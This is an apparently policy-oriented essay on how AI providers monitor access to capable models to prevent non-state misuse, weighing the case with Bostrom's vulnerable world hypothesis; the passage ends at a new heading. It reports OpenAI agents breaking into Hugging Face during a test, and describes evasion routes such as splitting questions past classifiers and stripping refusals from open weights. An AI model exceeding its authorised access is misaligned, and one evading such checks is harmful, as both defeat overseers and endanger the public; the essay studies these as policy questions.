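# Monitoring access to capable AI models to prevent misuse by non-state actors

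## What access monitoring is and the argument for it

Access monitoring is the practice of checking who uses an AI model, recording and examining what they do with it, and limiting their access accordingly. Companies that run powerful models do this mainly through their own terms of service, and they began doing more of it in 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic started asking some users of its chatbot Claude for a government identity document and a selfie. No other major chatbot had such a check at the time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). Defenders of such checks worry most that one person or a small group could use a model to kill large numbers of people, or to attack computer systems that large numbers of people depend on.

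Whether a company can monitor how a model is used depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its provider or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet, so every request passes through those computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and the developer cannot see what happens after the download.

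### One dangerous request

If a man with no scientific training wants to kill strangers and asks a hosted chatbot how to grow and spread a lethal pathogen, the provider has several chances to stop him.

Someone who wants to misuse a model has to open an account. The provider may learn little more than an email address or a payment card, but even that helps it turn away people it has already banned. It can also cap how much a customer may ask. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which combines such caps with screening for "users with high output needs". That screening would miss someone who asks only a few questions about one pathogen.

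The user may then face an identity check, known in banking as a know-your-customer check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal about rented computing power, describes this as verifying a client's identity and intent before giving access to a sensitive service. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a passport, driving licence or national identity card and sometimes takes a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them, for instance when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic asks for identification only when someone wants certain abilities or as part of routine checks, so many users will never be asked.

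Even a genuine passport reveals very little about what its owner is planning. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, which opposes broad know-your-customer rules, gives the example of a security tester working for rural hospitals and a member of a ransomware gang (criminals who lock up a victim's computers and demand payment) who both ask a model to help map a network's exposed services. Their requests are identical, so only facts about the two people distinguish them, and the criminal will lie about his. A verified name can still make a later ban harder to evade and give the police someone to look for. It also makes tiered access possible, in which verified users get abilities that the model refuses to everyone else. Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of such access since 6 October 2026.

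When someone asks a dangerous question, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A misuse classifier, an automatic system for detecting dangerous requests and answers, may also block the exchange or flag it for later review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers among several detection tools, alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares material with digital fingerprints of known items. The company adds that some risks only become visible over a long conversation or across several. Someone who splits a dangerous question into twenty innocent-looking ones may therefore get past a filter that checks each message alone, but the messages together may still form a pattern.

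Nobody can find that pattern later unless the provider has kept the messages. Data retention means storing requests and answers for a set time so that they can be examined. Some organisations have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps nothing. Anthropic has required these organisations to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on before their staff can get vetted access for security work.

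If a system flags a conversation, a person may read it. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the message, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time, and then dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. OpenAI uses human reviewers because, as it acknowledges, automated systems detect signals but not intent. A classifier might flag a novelist writing about a plague or a student revising for a microbiology exam. Each would be a false positive, a harmless user or request that the system wrongly flags as dangerous.

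When reviewers find a serious enough violation, the provider bans the user. OpenAI's ban also covers the user's other accounts and any attempts to open new ones, and the user can appeal. Most users who break the rules face no further action. OpenAI reports a user to the police only when a conversation points to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

### Two cases that reached the end of the chain

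In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured another twenty-seven in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier, in June 2025, over descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They banned the account but told nobody outside the company because they had found no credible and imminent threat. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public. This weakens the case for bans. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for going to the police, and O'Leary wrote that it would have reported the account under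 the new criteria.

In the other case, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, deputies arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. He got eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns, though he had claimed in messages that he did, so it is uncertain whether the report prevented a murder.

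A shooting requires no expert advice from an AI model. In both cases the logs gave OpenAI evidence of intent, so access monitoring can work in two different ways. It can withhold help from someone who needs it, which achieves something only if the help matters and he can't get it elsewhere. It can also reveal a plan that someone has typed into a chat window. This can work even when the model's help is worthless, but it relies on dangerous people continuing to confide in a service that they know may read what they write. The argument for monitoring capable models is mostly about withholding help, but the cases that make the news are mostly about discovered intent, so they aren't evidence that monitoring has stopped a biological weapon.

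### The same request on a private computer

Someone with a question about a pathogen can avoid monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it at home, which requires no account or proof of identity. No company can then screen his questions with a classifier, review logs of them or report them to the police. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such questions, but people can alter a model's files until it stops refusing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models largely lack the safeguards that providers add at the time of use, and that attackers can work on the weights with few restrictions.

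Cloud companies might be able to monitor some use of open-weight models, because the large ones need more computing power than most people own, and users can rent it. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider three ways to do this. A company could check its customers' identities, though critics have called that incompatible with privacy rules. It could scan what customers run, though for those who rent bare hardware this might need advances in confidential computing, techniques that process data without exposing it. It could also look for unusual surges of computing, such as when someone searches a large amount of code for security holes, but nobody knows whether such a surge would stand out from ordinary heavy use. Goemans and colleagues think these signals are most promising in combination, but say that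 nobody has yet investigated in depth whether any of this is feasible.

### Which people, which models, which harms

A non-state actor is an individual, criminal gang, terrorist group or other small group that does not act for a government. Governments also misuse hosted models. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. But the argument concentrates on non-state actors because a government that loses its account can still turn to its own laboratories and specialists, while a person acting alone may have no alternative.

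In this argument, a capable model is one that can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a damaging cyberattack. GPT-6 Astra is a clear example of the cyber risk. OpenAI (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI planned to release the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first.

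A model can become more capable after release. Goemans and colleagues describe how users get more out of the same model by giving it tools, linking several copies together or letting it compute for longer. A developer that tested a model thoroughly before release may not have tested what somebody builds from it a year later. That is a reason to keep monitoring how people use hosted models. It is also a reason to worry about open-weight models, since computing for longer lets weaker models close part of the gap with stronger ones.

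The help that matters is uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than with the other means available. A model that can recite a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who already has the textbook. A model's high score on a virology exam does not establish that a novice using it would get further in a laboratory, so researchers also run uplift trials, which measure what people and models achieve together.

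*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines misuse to include fraud, disinformation and sexual abuse imagery as well as weapons and hacking. The argument here concerns only two harms: weapons that cause mass casualties, above all biological and chemical ones, and damaging cyberattacks. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge halt a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that nothing on that scale has happened yet, judging by the incidents the leading companies have disclosed.

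That bill also covers a model escaping its developer's control, a risk that needs a separate argument from the one for monitoring customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and no malicious customer had asked them to. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That may be right, and some of the same technical tools may help both to stop malicious customers and to control models, but checking customers' identities would not have prevented the break-in.

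Access monitoring differs from surveillance of a whole population because a provider sees only what people type into its own service, and anyone who objects can avoid that service. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose vulnerable-world hypothesis supplies the most sweeping argument for surveillance, has in mind preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a crime before they carry it out. The difference is large, but it can shrink. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. The Cato Institute points out that American bank-reporting law lets the Treasury designate a bank as an agent of the government, and fears that broad customer checks in AI would quietly turn AI laboratories into government agents too.

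### Five premises

The argument for access monitoring then runs as follows.

1. Some non-state actors would cause mass harm if they could.
2. Capable models make them more able to.
3. Checking identities and watching use stops a meaningful share of them.
4. They cannot easily get equal help elsewhere.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the costs, and no lighter measure does as well.

Therefore providers should monitor access to capable models.

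When monitoring works by withholding help, weakness in one premise compounds weakness in the next. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring turns away half of the would-be attackers a model would have helped, and that half of those turned away find equal help elsewhere. Monitoring then prevents a quarter of the added harm, and premise 5 holds only if preventing that quarter justifies the full burden of monitoring. If monitoring turned away only a tenth of the attackers, or if nine in ten of those turned away found equal help elsewhere, it would prevent only a twentieth of the added harm.

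People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. On premise 2, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, observe that developers' own reports and the government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that extremists will adopt AI as it spreads through everyday software, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both could be right, since AI's usual effect on terrorism could be gradual even if it enabled a rare catastrophe.

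The Cato Institute objects mostly to premises 3 to 5. It breaks the logic of know-your-customer rules into eight steps, including that detection is precise, that nobody misuses the data and that detection leads to enforcement, and disputes nearly all of them. But it accepts such checks when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its strongest systems. So even if the argument for monitoring is too weak to justify recording everybody's conversations, it may still justify asking users for their names before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities.

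The premises can also hold for one harm and fail for the other. Premise 2 has to be judged separately for each, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself but can only advise on a biological weapon. Somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Premise 4 depends on how good the freely available tools are at the particular task. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, relays the security firm CrowdStrike's account of an attacker who raided South Korean financial firms with a free hacking tool, ARTEX, while also using commercial models, including Claude Code. By her account he used the free tool for most of the work, so it's far from clear how much a ban from Claude would have hindered him. Premise 5 depends on who else needs the same help. Security staff need to know how break-ins work to prevent them, so any restriction on attackers could hinder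 them too. Presumably far fewer people have an honest need for help in making a pathogen deadlier, so refusing it does less harm.

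## The vulnerable-world argument for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen to a civilization that discovered a very easy way to cause mass destruction. He concluded that it might survive only by watching everyone on Earth all the time, which goes far beyond anything AI companies do to monitor their customers. A much smaller proposal in the same paper, about who should be able to make DNA, closely resembles access monitoring.

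### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention, discovery or idea. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He adds that a ball can't be put back once it is drawn, because we can't un-invent a technology.

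To show what a black ball might look like, he rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce, but nobody knew that in 1933. In the rewritten history, anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

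In this imaginary history, Szilard has no good options. If he says nothing, other physicists will discover the method. If he asks them to stop publishing, he must either explain why, which spreads the secret, or fail to convince them. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the students forced out of their departments would wonder what the danger was, and some of them would work it out, as would scientists abroad.

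The government could try to remove the ingredients, but civilization needs metal, and pieces of glass would remain for a long time. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the government would pay informants, raid homes, monitor digital activity continuously and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

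None of this is evidence that such a technology exists, but it shows that people are safe from home-made nuclear bombs because of a fact about physics that nobody chose or knew in advance. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a real case that came close to such a technology. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. Only the difficulty of getting plutonium, which is scarce and controlled by an international treaty, kept such a bomb out of reach.

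### The exact hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point have capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features.

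1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people and intercept them reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving the world's coordination problems, particularly when countries believe that their vital security is at stake.
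3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

This describes the present world. Well-run countries try to prevent murder, and people still commit it.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks that even people who deeply distrust government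 surveillance would accept much more of it if that were the only way to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom notes that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were tiny by this standard. Most of the attacks that AI companies want to prevent are tiny by it too. Someone who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is false can still want AI companies to check their customers, because these smaller attacks are also worth preventing, but they can't justify the checks by pointing to a billion deaths.

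### Five people and a year

The argument for surveillance rests mainly on what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This exists when a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in a world with limited preventive policing and global governance, actors willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves would very probably devastate it. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability.

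In the "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people working for a year can produce a single bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, but a well-funded group such as al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team working for a year can make a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years. The work is equally hard in both scenarios, but only one team has to succeed with the biological agent to devastate civilization, while many would have to succeed with bombs.

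Bostrom's original "easy nukes" case counts as a Type-1 vulnerability because hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating. How many people would actually do so is a separate question, and it matters more for bombs than for a pathogen that needs only one willing team.

The two teams also help show how a capable AI model could be dangerous without being a black ball itself. If it let five semi-skilled people do something that previously required specialists, or do it in one year instead of ten, it could turn an existing technology into a Type-1 vulnerability. Whether models provide that much uplift is an empirical question that Bostrom's thought experiments can't settle.

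His other types of vulnerability have little to do with who may use a chatbot. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilization and have an incentive to, for instance because whichever side launches its nuclear missiles first will survive. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating, as it would be if global warming were much worse than it is. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and destroys civilization by accident, as would happen if a physics experiment turned the planet into strange matter.

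*Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (David Manheim, 2018) adds the possibility that a certain kind of complexity can itself be a source of risk. Watching individuals for signs of malice would presumably do little to reduce that risk.

### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed. Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

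Restricting all technological development would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about avoiding particular dangers. Researchers could stay away from laser isotope separation, which might make it cheaper to enrich uranium for a bomb, and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. He calls this differential technological development. It can delay the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem if some technology remains much easier to attack with than to defend against.

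Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to attack, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would need to devastate civilization. Suppose the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, the first three ranges are within their reach. Halving their number to 500 would put only about 30 per cent of the third range (on a logarithmic scale) out of reach, which is a tenth of the total risk. If a million people were willing, halving their number would reduce the risk by only a twentieth.

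Global governance is mainly a remedy for dangerous behaviour by states. It matters for Type-1 cases because a country that fails to police its own residents could endanger everybody else. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused the necessary controls because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent member" of the international community. But even a world government that could settle every dispute between countries would still have to find five people making such a pathogen in a laboratory.

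Bostrom settles on preventive policing after finding a gap in each of several gentler measures. Governments can suppress dangerous information, but someone else may rediscover it. Restricting access to materials and instruments doesn't work if they are already everywhere, like the glass and metal in his example. Threats of punishment don't deter attackers who are willing to die, and caution at one laboratory won't stop a malicious individual elsewhere. He thinks a state that watched people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack could deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 cases using existing technology. How well this worked would depend on how long the preparations took, how visible they were and whether they looked different from innocent activity.

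Bostrom thinks the gentler measures can't protect against every possible black ball, but he calls restricting access to materials and instruments a great way to reduce some threats. Monitoring access to AI models is a measure of this kind. If a particular danger depends on an instrument that few people can get, the case for restricting access doesn't depend on the rest of his argument, and there is no need for surveillance in people's homes.

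### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive preventive policing with a hypothetical system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most indoor spaces. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

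AI companies monitor their users through a similar sequence of steps, but the freedom tag records almost everything a person does, wherever they are.

Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The price is hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate what such a system would really cost. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once a year, officers would have to deal with about 22 million false alarms a day.

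He describes less sweeping versions in his notes. A government might make only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags, or it might bar people under weak suspicion from getting the equipment and materials they would need. The second option is close to what an AI company does when it refuses someone access to a dangerous capability. He also thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

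#### Why it would have to be ready in advance

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a black ball appears, they might not have time to build the surveillance they need. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and politicians would need more time to win support for it. Governments might have only days or hours to react. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory publishing an article, and a blogger who wants page views then explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. A clear danger also doesn't guarantee quick action. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament.

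He therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity for intensive surveillance and leave most of it unused until an emergency. He admits that this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system ready to be used for oppression. But he argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. The design could also make abuse harder, for example by requiring several independent parties to approve the system's use and by showing each official only the information they legitimately need.

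The vulnerable-world argument sets no limit on surveillance. An unknown invention could always appear, so there is always a reason to prepare for one, however much surveillance already exists. The argument can justify a particular amount only with an estimate of how likely the danger is.

The vulnerable-world argument applies to AI services in a more limited way. A provider can't search conversations it has already deleted, and it would struggle to verify all its customers at short notice. These are good reasons to develop identity checks and classifiers before anyone urgently needs them. But unlike Szilard, the provider of a hosted model can withdraw its invention. If a model turns out to be much more dangerous than tests suggested, the company can switch it off while it works out who should have access. This would be expensive and unpopular with customers, but it makes constant advance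 surveillance less necessary. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

#### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says that his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He explicitly declines to judge the overall balance, and he does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon.

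The summary of policy implications at the start of Bostrom's paper can give a stronger impression, because he writes there that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". That claim is only about a general capacity. Catherine Brewer (2022) does reach a verdict in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*. After considering the costs and benefits of surveillance and relaxing the hypothesis's assumptions one at a time, she concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand.

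### From DNA machines to AI models

Bostrom doesn't discuss who should have access to AI models, but his closest proposal concerns DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. He suggests having a small number of closely monitored providers offer synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He would also tighten know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers and expand background checks for staff in certain laboratories. A hosted AI model with access monitoring works in a similar way, because customers receive the model's outputs while the provider keeps the model itself.

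Monitoring such a service takes far less surveillance than monitoring a population. The Panopticon has to cover every home because, in the worst cases, someone could make the weapon anywhere out of ordinary materials. If making it requires something that only a few companies can supply, the attacker has to go to one of them. Those companies can examine orders without knowing anything else about their customers, and they have no reason to watch people who never order. A government can check whether the system works by inspecting a few companies instead of billions of people.

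Monitoring access to AI could be less effective and more intrusive than monitoring DNA synthesis in some respects. Bostrom's plan works only if people can't buy their own synthesis machines, but they can already get their own open-weight AI models, many of them free. Few people have any reason to order DNA, while hundreds of millions use ChatGPT, so watching a handful of AI providers can still mean watching a large part of the population. A DNA order also specifies the sequence the customer wants, whereas a question to a chatbot may reveal little about what the person will do with the answer.

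Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in existing checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens. Attackers can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks focus on biological materials even though information and technology are becoming the greater concern. Monitoring AI models could help with the second weakness, since chatbots supply information. It does not address the first, and attackers can switch AI providers much more easily than they can move to a laboratory abroad.

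The value of partial protection also depends on how common capable attackers are. Suppose that ten groups a year would otherwise succeed in releasing a pathogen that kills billions. If monitoring stopped nine of them, civilization would still be devastated within about a year. If only one group a century would otherwise succeed, stopping nine in ten such groups would raise the expected wait from a hundred years to a thousand. Imperfect monitoring of a few providers could therefore be extremely valuable where such attackers are rare, but nearly worthless in the world of "easy nukes". People who defend access monitoring by saying that civilization is about to become that vulnerable are relying on the scenario in which monitoring would help least.

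### Is invention really like drawing from an urn?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, objects that the urn makes invention look random. When his car breaks down, he writes, he takes it to a mechanic with a good mental map of which parts do what and which are likely to fail, rather than despairing over its tens of thousands of parts or insisting that the manufacturer monitor them all continuously. He wants researchers to map which possible technologies depend on which others, so that people can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He thinks this is possible because engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, and he points to forecasting methods already applied to the aerospace industry.

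Bostrom himself had already qualified the urn metaphor, suggesting that the balls might have textures that give some clue to their colour, and that elastic bands might connect them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The hypothesis requires only that the urn contains a black ball and that someone will eventually draw it, not that invention is random. Even if we knew exactly which technologies were dangerous, keeping everyone away from them would take cooperation between rival laboratories and governments, which the semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

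The map could also be dangerous. Like Szilard, its makers could hardly warn people about an easy weapon without revealing that one exists and roughly where to look. Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. Still, mapping makes sense as an addition to Bostrom's policies, which is how Ćirković presents it. AI companies do a small part of it whenever they test a new model for dangerous abilities. Tiered access requires these tests, because companies can't reserve an ability for vetted users until they know the model has it.

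### Are small groups becoming more destructive?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, doubts that the world is moving towards anything like "easy nukes". He had never seen a data series showing that guns, germs, computer hacking or other tools are letting small groups do more and more damage, as many people in technology say. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

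This is evidence against the idea that the danger has been growing steadily, but much weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive suddenly and without a trend. Nielsen gives the example of an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains with a protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, so their historical record would be reassuring. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make some oxygen and a spark and might set the whole landscape alight, though Nielsen admits that he hasn't done the detailed calculations.

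Sandberg's remark about support teams is especially relevant to AI. If the worst weapons need many skilled people, and this has kept small groups from becoming more destructive, then a machine that could replace some of those people might end the pattern. Hanson wrote in 2018, before any such machine existed, so his data can't show whether today's models do this.

Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He complains that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. But he also says that the vulnerable world hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. Anyone who uses it to justify a specific policy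 therefore has to supply their own estimate of its probability, and nobody has a good method for doing that.

Hanson also fears that policy built around unlikely extremes will turn out badly, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every frightening scenario that calls for more government, someone can describe another that calls for less, and it may be very hard to weigh one against the other.

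### Could defences catch up?

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that technological progress can reduce the chance of drawing a black ball, provided that it is broad and fast. He reasons that many dangerous inventions have an antidote. Good vaccines or cheap protective masks, for example, could make an engineered virus much less of a threat. A civilization that draws one ball at a time may get the virus long before the vaccine. Drawing many balls at once gives it a better chance of getting both together, and drawing quickly reduces the time it spends exposed.

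Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can end, which in his account happens when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. Nielsen adds that no technology is dangerous entirely on its own. Fire is much easier to live with in a city that has firefighters, fire-resistant materials and building laws, and how bad a pathogen is depends partly on people's immune systems.

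Both sides accept that defences can work but disagree about whether they will arrive in time. After a vaccine is discovered, it still has to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to release a pathogen only once, in one place. Faster progress speeds up defences, but it also gives attackers their tools sooner.

The argument is probably stronger for cyberattacks than for pathogens, because a software company can send customers a fix over the internet, while a vaccine has to be made in bulk and injected.

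### Would surveillance make the danger worse?

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival country left to show that things could be better. Tabarrok goes further and argues that a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe. Its rulers would want above all to stay in power, so they would have reason to develop the weapons they denied to everyone else.

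Ćirković suggests that surveillance could also create new attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilization. If so, surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism would produce more of these people, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

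The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how often it happens. Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan, and even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Ćirković also concedes that something like the Panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough. The effect seems much less likely when a company only closes someone's account, unless a government starts using the company's records for other purposes.

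Bostrom says he will write "almost nothing" about the potential downsides of surveillance and global governance, partly because people already know them well. Hanson objects that someone who looks for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new disadvantages. This seems right. An author can make a *pro tanto* argument and leave the disadvantages for later, but nobody should act on it until someone has looked for them equally hard.

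Nielsen tries to make the choice less stark by asking whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that so little has been tried. Existing systems usually have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He doesn't yet have a design, so his proposal is a research programme and doesn't answer the objections.

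AI companies could try parts of the surveillance proposal on a much smaller scale than a whole society. Anthropic already divides the work a little by using an outside firm for identity checks. Competition is harder to use well because it lets customers leave a provider that intrudes too much, but also lets an attacker move to whichever provider checks least.

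## How many people would use such power

The argument for access monitoring assumes that some non-state actors would cause mass harm if they could. Almost nobody denies this, but how many such people there are and how competent they would be is harder to establish, and the answers are very different for people who would commit mass killings and people who would break into computers.

### One person in a million

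Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks the existence of such people almost follows from the law of large numbers. If destroying a city were easy, any given person would have some small chance of wanting to do it. They might be driven by ideological hatred, revenge, delusions, or just curiosity. Among billions of people, even a tiny chance would mean that many wanted to do it. Bostrom finds this especially plausible once one such attack has happened, because everyone would then have the idea in mind.

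Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and would ignore any threat of punishment. That would be more than 8,000 people today. He doesn't derive the figure from data, so it is best to treat it as an illustration. He argues that because some of these people are willing to die, deterrence would be inadequate against a destructive enough weapon even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. People with some of the motives he lists seem easier to deter, though. Extortionists, for example, presumably want to survive and spend the money.

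Willingness also depends on how much work the attack takes. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes the Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if he could press a button that would kill millions of people. Someone who would press a button might not spend a year in a laboratory to prepare an attack. The share of people willing to attack therefore probably rises as attacks get easier.

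### From willing people to attacks

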